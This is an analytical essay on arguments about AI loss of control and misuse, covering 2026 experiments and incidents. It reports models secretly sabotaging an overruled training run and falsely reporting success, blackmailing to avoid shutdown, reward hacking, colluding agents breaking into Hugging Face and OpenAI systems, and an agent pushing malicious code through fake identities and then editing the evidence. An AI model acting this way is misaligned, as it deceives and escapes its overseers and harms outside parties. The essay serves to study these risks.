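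He doesn't think other AI systems can be relied on to stop a rogue one, because companies train their models in similar ways and many could fail together. He also shares Christiano's doubts about testing.

Critics objected that Amodei had misdescribed the stronger case. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference. If a system values a hundred things and can completely satisfy 99 of them with one unit of resources each, it will spend 99 units on those and everything else it can get on the hundredth, so for anyone in its way it is effectively the same as a machine with a single goal.

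This criticism is fair, because Amodei treats single-minded behaviour as a hidden assumption when it is a conclusion that Yudkowsky argues for. But it doesn't answer Amodei's point about methods. A model that has learned to work in certain ways, such as by asking permission, may never try to maximise anything.

Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether current models are a good guide to superintelligence. He expects at least some of what researchers learn about models' personalities to carry over to more capable systems, which would allow developers to find and fix problems as they go. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much more capable system to lose these traits, because it will be better than people at finding whatever works. They also expect fixes that worked on weaker systems to fail on one powerful enough for the failure to be fatal. They therefore want an international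 ban on superintelligence, whereas Amodei rejects even a pause.

### Using AI to make a pathogen

Misuse does not require a misaligned system. Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks the people able to cause mass death seldom want to. Someone who could make a biological weapon is probably highly trained and has a promising career to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and discipline. If a model could guide an ordinary person through the work, that protection would disappear.

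Skilled attackers exist. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious agent. According to Anthropic's measurements, models may have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas by mid-2025.

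Amodei says the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that few violent people would spend months on a project that might infect them. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes possible. But across millions of users over several years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could cause millions of casualties or more.

Millions of deaths would still be very far from extinction. People differ in their resistance to disease, they isolate themselves once they know about an outbreak, and some live on remote islands or at polar research stations. An outbreak can also end without reaching everyone. A hostile AI could be more dangerous than a human attacker because it might keep attacking the survivors.

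Amodei does discuss one kind of organism that might kill everyone. The molecules of living things have a "handedness", like a left or right glove, and in 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating "mirror life", organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness. Existing organisms might not be able to break down mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. The scientists thought such bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades, and Amodei fears that a much more capable AI could shorten that time. He acknowledges great uncertainty about whether anyone can make them and what they would do. The argument for extinction through misuse is much weaker than the argument for mass death, since it depends heavily on an organism that nobody has made.

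### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that humanity could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Companies serve people's interests partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and fought the wars, these institutions could neglect most people and still prosper.

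Each step might look sensible at the time. A company that insists on human managers could lose business to one that uses faster and cheaper AI, and a government that relies on human analysts could fall behind its rivals. Good alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because every system could be doing what its owner asked. Grey and Segerie classify such dangers as systemic, meaning they come from how AI fits into society and don't require any particular system to misbehave. The category includes people's growing dependence on AI for mental work they used to do themselves, and so much AI-generated content that it becomes hard to tell what is true.

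People might keep their property and live comfortably while their share of the world's wealth and power shrank to almost nothing. Extinction would follow only if an economy that could run without people also deprived them of the land, energy or food they depended on, and they could no longer stop it.

Voters and owners can still take decisions back from AI, but perhaps nobody will notice when they lose that ability. A country whose hospitals, courts and power stations all ran on AI would still have the legal right to switch it off, but doing so could be disastrous.

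### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI is something like a new species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories after engineers knew how to generate it. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to depend on it, and argue that the last is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

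That delay lets people control how much power they give AI. A business is unlikely to put a system that has misinterpreted simpler orders in charge of a factory. A machine that followed orders literally enough to turn the world into paper clips would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect perfect alignment, and rely instead on limited access, monitoring and a resilient society.

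This is a good answer to systems that fail openly, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well while people are deciding whether to trust it, which is the kind that Carlsmith and Amodei worry about. Some adoption has also been much faster than electricity's. Amodei wrote that by January some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI. AI research could therefore speed up inside a few companies long before most hospitals or banks had changed how they work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained access that nobody had given them.

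Slow adoption is little comfort against gradual disempowerment either, because slow adoption is how it would happen.

### Machines built to obey

Yann LeCun thinks engineers can build obedience into AI. He proposes "objective-driven" AI, which would predict the results of possible actions and choose the action that best met an objective set by people, within guardrails it could not override. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so there is no reason to expect machines to develop it.

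The coffee robot example is a reply to the claim about evolution, since the robot avoids being switched off without any urge to dominate. A different problem with the proposed design is that somebody has to define its objective and guardrails. Brookings agrees with LeCun that AI systems are tools that do what people tell them, but considers alignment a major unsolved problem because people may specify a task badly. In one test, researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human to get past a check meant to block bots. GPT-4 told the worker it was a person with impaired vision, though nobody had asked it to lie.

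Soares thinks that making a system defer to people completely would require understanding and controlling its internal workings far better than researchers now can. Carlsmith is more hopeful. A perfect butler makes plans and understands power but still does as he is told, so a capable planner can be obedient. Frontier developers have mostly built their products on large language models, not on LeCun's design. If LeCun is right, his argument gives them a reason to change designs, but it offers little reassurance about the systems they are building now.

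### Thorstad's criticisms

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that instrumental convergence combines three claims of very different strength. Power may help agents achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents would pursue it, and still less that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

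Not every misaligned system would be dangerous. One that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything. Thorstad accepts that training can produce somewhat faulty aims, but notes that many known examples come from very simple systems and that none involves aims nearly this extreme. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

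That answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, but not that it would act on that understanding. Carlsmith points out that if people train a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it start winning. In the same way, a system could know exactly what people mean by "good" and pursue something else. A reply in a short conversation is also weak evidence of what a model will do halfway through a long task.

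Thorstad shows that nobody has established that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic power. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's warning more than Amodei's, because their argument depends on something close to that claim. In Amodei's version, the danger could come from a small fraction of systems that turn out badly.

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, and Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and others in 2021. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the different rewards it might have:

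Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, V*(*s*) is the total reward from acting as well as possible from then on, and E is the average over possible rewards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and his colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards, and that moving towards more options is usually the best choice.

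For example, suppose that an agent must end up permanently in one of six states, one of which is being switched off, and that it values all six differently. If the values are assigned at random, being switched off has the highest value one time in six, and the agent does better by staying on the other five times.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called "Dreamland", which replaces the single off state with a sealed area of, say, twenty connected states where the agent only counts sheep. Twenty of the 25 states where the agent could end up are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning most agents will go there. If so, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if that conclusion is absurd, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, including resistance to being switched off.

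He adds that developers don't assign goals at random. Most shuffled versions of an agent's values would lead it to avoid shutdown, but that is weak evidence about an agent whose values came from training. Staying switched on also falls far short of disempowering humanity. These objections convincingly show that the theorem doesn't prove that real AI systems will seek dangerous amounts of power. The informal argument is still a reason to expect that some might.

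### Whether intelligence brings power

People often argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent AI would control the fate of humans. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of humanity's power comes from culture, technology and cooperation.

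AI systems could have those advantages too, because they learn from humanity's accumulated writing, can use existing technology, and can be run as millions of copies that work together. Soares argues that a would-be conqueror mainly lacks intelligence, because anyone with an internet connection can already obtain money anonymously and hire people to do physical work. He also expects sudden jumps in ability, because a molecular machine design that is 90 percent right may not work at all. Carlsmith answered that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that it took time before any could cross the Atlantic.

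Experiments and construction take time however clever the planner is, and Amodei accepts that this may limit AI. Such delays would give people more chances to notice and stop a takeover. But the delays matter much less if people themselves are building the factories and robots because the AI is useful.

### Which premises can be tested

Several of the premises are specific enough to check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as narrower claims, such as that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the argument, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

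Researchers can directly measure how well AI systems plan and how much they can do. They can also test whether training has given each new generation of models the wrong aims. Thorstad expects such failures to become rarer and milder as systems learn from a wider range of situations. If they became more frequent or more serious, that would count against his view.

Researchers could test instrumental convergence by giving models many different tasks in which extra access or avoiding shutdown would help. Following Thorstad's distinctions, they could record whether a model recognises the advantage, whether it takes it, and whether it still does so when people would be badly hurt. The premise about correction depends partly on institutions. Drills and real incidents can show how quickly a company notices a misbehaving system and whether it can shut the system down.

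People could confirm that a loss of power was permanent only after it had happened. Whether it would be a catastrophe is partly a moral question, which no experiment could settle. Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether methods that work on weaker systems will still work on the first system able to take over, and this is the hardest claim to test. Researchers can check whether their methods keep working from one generation to the next, but the only conclusive test would be to build that system.

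## What experiments and real incidents show

Researchers have tested parts of the loss-of-control argument by putting AI agents in situations where breaking the rules would help them. In 2026, agents also broke rules outside experiments, most seriously when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

### Models in invented workplaces

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models worked as agents in fictional companies. Some blackmailed a user to prevent their own shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six companies in new scenarios.

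In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project at Google DeepMind. The team planned to train a model to remove its internal representations of introspection. In the invented message history, Gemini had objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent, and the project lead had overruled Gemini and restricted its posting rights. Gemini then planted a file of zeros where the training run would look for its data, so the run appeared to succeed but changed nothing. Gemini reported a routine success and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

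The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its runs, 11 times in secret. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but most of them sometimes blocked or altered the training without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and the newer Opus 4.7 in 2.

With only 20 runs, a result of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about a third and three quarters, and a model that never misbehaved might still do so 15 percent of the time. The scenario also made misbehaviour more likely, because the researchers were looking for it and adjusted the details against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rate for another model may mean only that nobody found the version that would make it misbehave. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that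 it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the training in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

The script gave Gemini its objection, so the experiment is poor evidence of what the model would object to on its own. It is better evidence that a model with an objection may act on it secretly instead of refusing openly. How often this happens in ordinary work is unknown, because few workplaces resemble the one in the scenario.

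Some of the failures did not stem from a model's own motives. In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a dishonest founder mislead his investors and remove a suspicious payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to falsify board minutes. In a different run, it warned the investors even though the founder had told it to take no further action.

Newer models do better on the original tests. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress against blackmail in those scenarios. But they found new failures by writing new scenarios, and a model can improve on a published test without becoming equally reliable in other situations.

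### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have also studied whether training can give a model bad tendencies that nobody intended. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty reversed only part of the increase in misaligned answers, lowering the rate to between 20 and 25 percent.

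*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an attempt to replicate the effect in 12 open models, only 2 of which became misaligned consistently. Both came from families of models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger models generally showed the effect more strongly. Most models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept more than 90 percent of task performance. The Llama model has only 70 billion parameters, so the size at which the effect appears probably depends on the training data and on how researchers measure the effect.

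Misalignment is hard to measure. Another AI model usually judges whether the answers are misaligned, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which different judges gave the same answers substantially different scores. A model may also give bad answers because training has made it less capable rather than misaligned. To separate the two, the paper's benchmark compares each harmful kind of training with a similar harmless kind, and measures capability alongside misbehaviour.

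Remedies can also hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study in which three remedies in commercial use all reduced misbehaviour, but some of it came back when a prompt contained particular cues, including harmless ones. In the replication with 12 models, stopping training early removed the misalignment from one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

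These experiments support the premise that training does not reliably give models the aims developers want, and the link with model size is a reason for concern about frontier models. They don't show that ordinary training makes models malicious, since the researchers chose harmful examples on purpose. In practice, though, developers may reward bad behaviour without noticing.

### Learning to cheat the grader

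Like the racing-game program, an agent in training can sometimes earn a high score without doing its task properly, which researchers call "reward hacking".

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating became more common as the run went on. Agents looked for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. During the investigation, OpenAI also found that an agent tasked with recreating a software package had broken into its testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. The agent had briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then wrote that it just needed to solve the task.

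Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during the run. OpenAI thinks this began because it trains some agents to work in teams, and the behaviour spread to agents that were supposed to work alone.

OpenAI did not compare this training run with an otherwise identical one that never rewarded cheating, and it says only that the cheating may have contributed to the later attack. The company had also improved its detection methods with the incident in mind. But nobody had written a scenario to provoke the behaviour, so the incident is more direct evidence of what commercial training can produce than the tests set in invented workplaces.

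### AI help for novices in biology

Tests of biological misuse increasingly show that AI lets people do computer-based biology tasks they otherwise couldn't. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that AI agents matched or exceeded human experts on practical molecular biology tasks, such as designing DNA sequences and writing instructions for laboratory robots. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a little more than threefold. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

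The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

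Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), though chance could explain the gap. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong.

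So few people completed the central tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Anthropic's own measurements had suggested a doubling or tripling. The trial makes a tripling look unlikely for novices in a laboratory but leaves a doubling possible.

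The trial is also more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. On the other hand, the trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to join the separate steps into one project.

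More recent evidence is thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, compares the company's model with Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an aid to novices planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. It reports that Reflection's model gave less help. The trial was too small for statistical significance, involved no laboratory work and compared the models only with each other, so it can't show how much either helped. Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of comparable size using the models of late 2026.

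### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running AI agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and conduct, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the test involved tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart from one another. About 95 percent of the agents in the later attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

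Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them worked out that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. It asked for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were replying. About 1,200 eventually joined in, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

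The agents soon found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags. So they began a large joint project to fool the grader. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

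Some agents thought that data held by Hugging Face might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. Roughly 700 took part. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in.

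Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One paused, writing that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. By then agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research network, where they gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed OpenAI's involvement on 21 July. OpenAI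 says none of this affected its customers' data. It had never installed the check that the agents expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### What METR concluded

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August without payment. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They concluded that the attack grew out of a collective effort to cheat, and that the agents were trying more to learn how the grader worked than to steal answers. They also thought the group had achieved some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

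The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they did. In about 7 percent of the records, an agent successfully made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small trials, and the reasoning METR read showed that agents wanted to deceive the automated grader, not people. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst examples was a malicious code change with an innocent description.

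The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes and tended to accept the perspective of the agents they were reading about, so METR warns that its account may be too charitable. METR found no sign that the copies had lied, but it was not confident that it would have noticed.

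OpenAI attributes the incident partly to missing safeguards. It had switched off protections that customers' versions have, and its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a test the company built afterwards, adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT made agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. There were organizational failures too. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

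### Anthropic's cases and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its 30 July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. All four happened during tests built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open.

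| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation despite strong contrary evidence |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
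| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data in bulk and deleted records at a company whose name resembled its fictional target's | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not examined this case in the same depth |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had said repeatedly that it was in a simulation, but later withdrew that judgment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. The model behaved almost the same when the evidence that its surroundings were real was clearer, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and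 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. It found no cooperation between agents, no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence.

A British case that Anthropic assessed separately did involve concealment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

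Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. This rate applies to a difficult hacking test with open internet access and without the usual filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

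Newer Claude models behave better than Mythos 5, but still not well. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they are better at noticing a test. If the second explanation is right, the lower rates are weak evidence of how these models would behave when the consequences were real.

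### Other companies, and how rare such incidents are

Other developers have had similar incidents. A testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

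By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies before the summer's disclosures.

These lists leave out the agents that behaved properly, and Anthropic's search comes closest to counting them. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other internal work and found nothing as serious as the four known incidents. However, most of those records showed no sign of internet access, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that did. The search suggests that serious break-ins were very rare in Anthropic's internal work as a whole, but it can't show how common they were among agents that had a hard task, an open internet connection and no effective supervision.

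### Faulty tests or a warning

Many people who play down the incidents point to the conditions in which they happened. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that observers had lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's reached the internet by accident, and AISI had opened the connection on purpose. In his view, the failures shared a lack of monitoring. Anthropic also believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The damage was small in every case, and none of the cybersecurity tests resembled the way ordinary customers use the models.

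Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and a government institute, not a company, discovered the British case. These facts make a publicity stunt hard to believe, though some commentators suspected one, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Amodei had warned that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could cause a catastrophe. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, and he wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot".

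Martin and Amodei are largely answering different questions. Poor isolation and monitoring explain how the agents reached real companies and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why so many agents carried on after noticing that they had no permission. A better-behaved agent would have reported that its task was impossible. Safeguards can make up for that failing only as long as they work, and the Hugging Face agents got past OpenAI's safeguards by combining previously unknown security flaws.

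Amodei's argument also has a weak point, because he assumes that misalignment will stay the same while abilities grow. The improvement in newer Claude models, if real, suggests that it may not. His description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" also makes them sound more united than they were. They interfered with one another's work, ignored requests to stop and sometimes refused to participate. More capable agents might not have formed the mistaken belief about the grader that prompted the attack, but they could also have been harder to detect. OpenAI's early warnings included a crashed server and odd uses of credentials, which a more skilful group might have avoided.

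### From these incidents to extinction

The incidents support some premises of the loss-of-control argument much better than others. They leave little doubt that agents can carry out long, complicated plans. The Hugging Face agents divided up the work, found unknown security flaws and kept the operation going for days. The incidents also show that training can produce conduct developers don't want. But the agents behaved that way to pass a test. Thorstad's objection still applies, since an agent can care far too little about a stranger's computer system and still care enough about human life that it wouldn't kill people to succeed.

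The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. This is close to what Bostrom predicted, and it happened without a test designed to provoke it. The theory also predicts self-preservation, but agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, and other agents persuaded them to do so. The theory can accommodate this, because an agent loses little by stopping if many others will carry on with the same aim. But it suggests that people shouldn't rely on resistance to shutdown as a warning sign of a dangerous system.

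People did correct the agents, but slowly and with some luck. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running early on 12 July. METR could not find out why, but suspects that an unrelated process ended them. In the British case, a volunteer's caution prevented the worst outcome, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several instances.

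None of the incidents shows whether AI could keep power permanently. The agents ran on computers that their developers could turn off, and an agent pursuing a good test score has little reason to keep control of anything after getting it. The agents also did not control factories, weapons or laboratories, so even a much more capable group would still need a way to harm people on a large scale.

The most relevant question about motive is whether the agents would have been willing to do something much more harmful in other circumstances. That question is still open, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover it. Researchers can hardly test this with real victims, and simulations may give misleading answers. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

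## How fast AI capabilities are growing

Amodei's case for slowing down rests partly on his claim that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Checking that claim requires a test that stays hard long enough to show a trend, and most don't. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the yearly AI Index, reports that tests expected to last for years now become saturated within months. On a saturated test, the best models get nearly everything right, so scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are the best-known attempts to get around this problem.

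### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the technology, builds its index from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. The method comes from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B link all three tests, and Epoch can place both models and all the tests on one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

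score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its index score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 174 would score 80 percent.

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI set the index's scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 165 doesn't mean that a model is 10 percent more capable than GPT-5.

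Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months. Epoch judged in its 11 November newsletter that the new record beat the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later.

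One record is weak evidence of acceleration. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but Epoch had it at 169 by November, possibly because Epoch periodically updates the results behind the index. That three-point change is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead. A single score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies between fields. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

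### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI capability in a unit people can understand, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and times them. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time increases, and the 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half.

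A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

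Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists the figures up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reports the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

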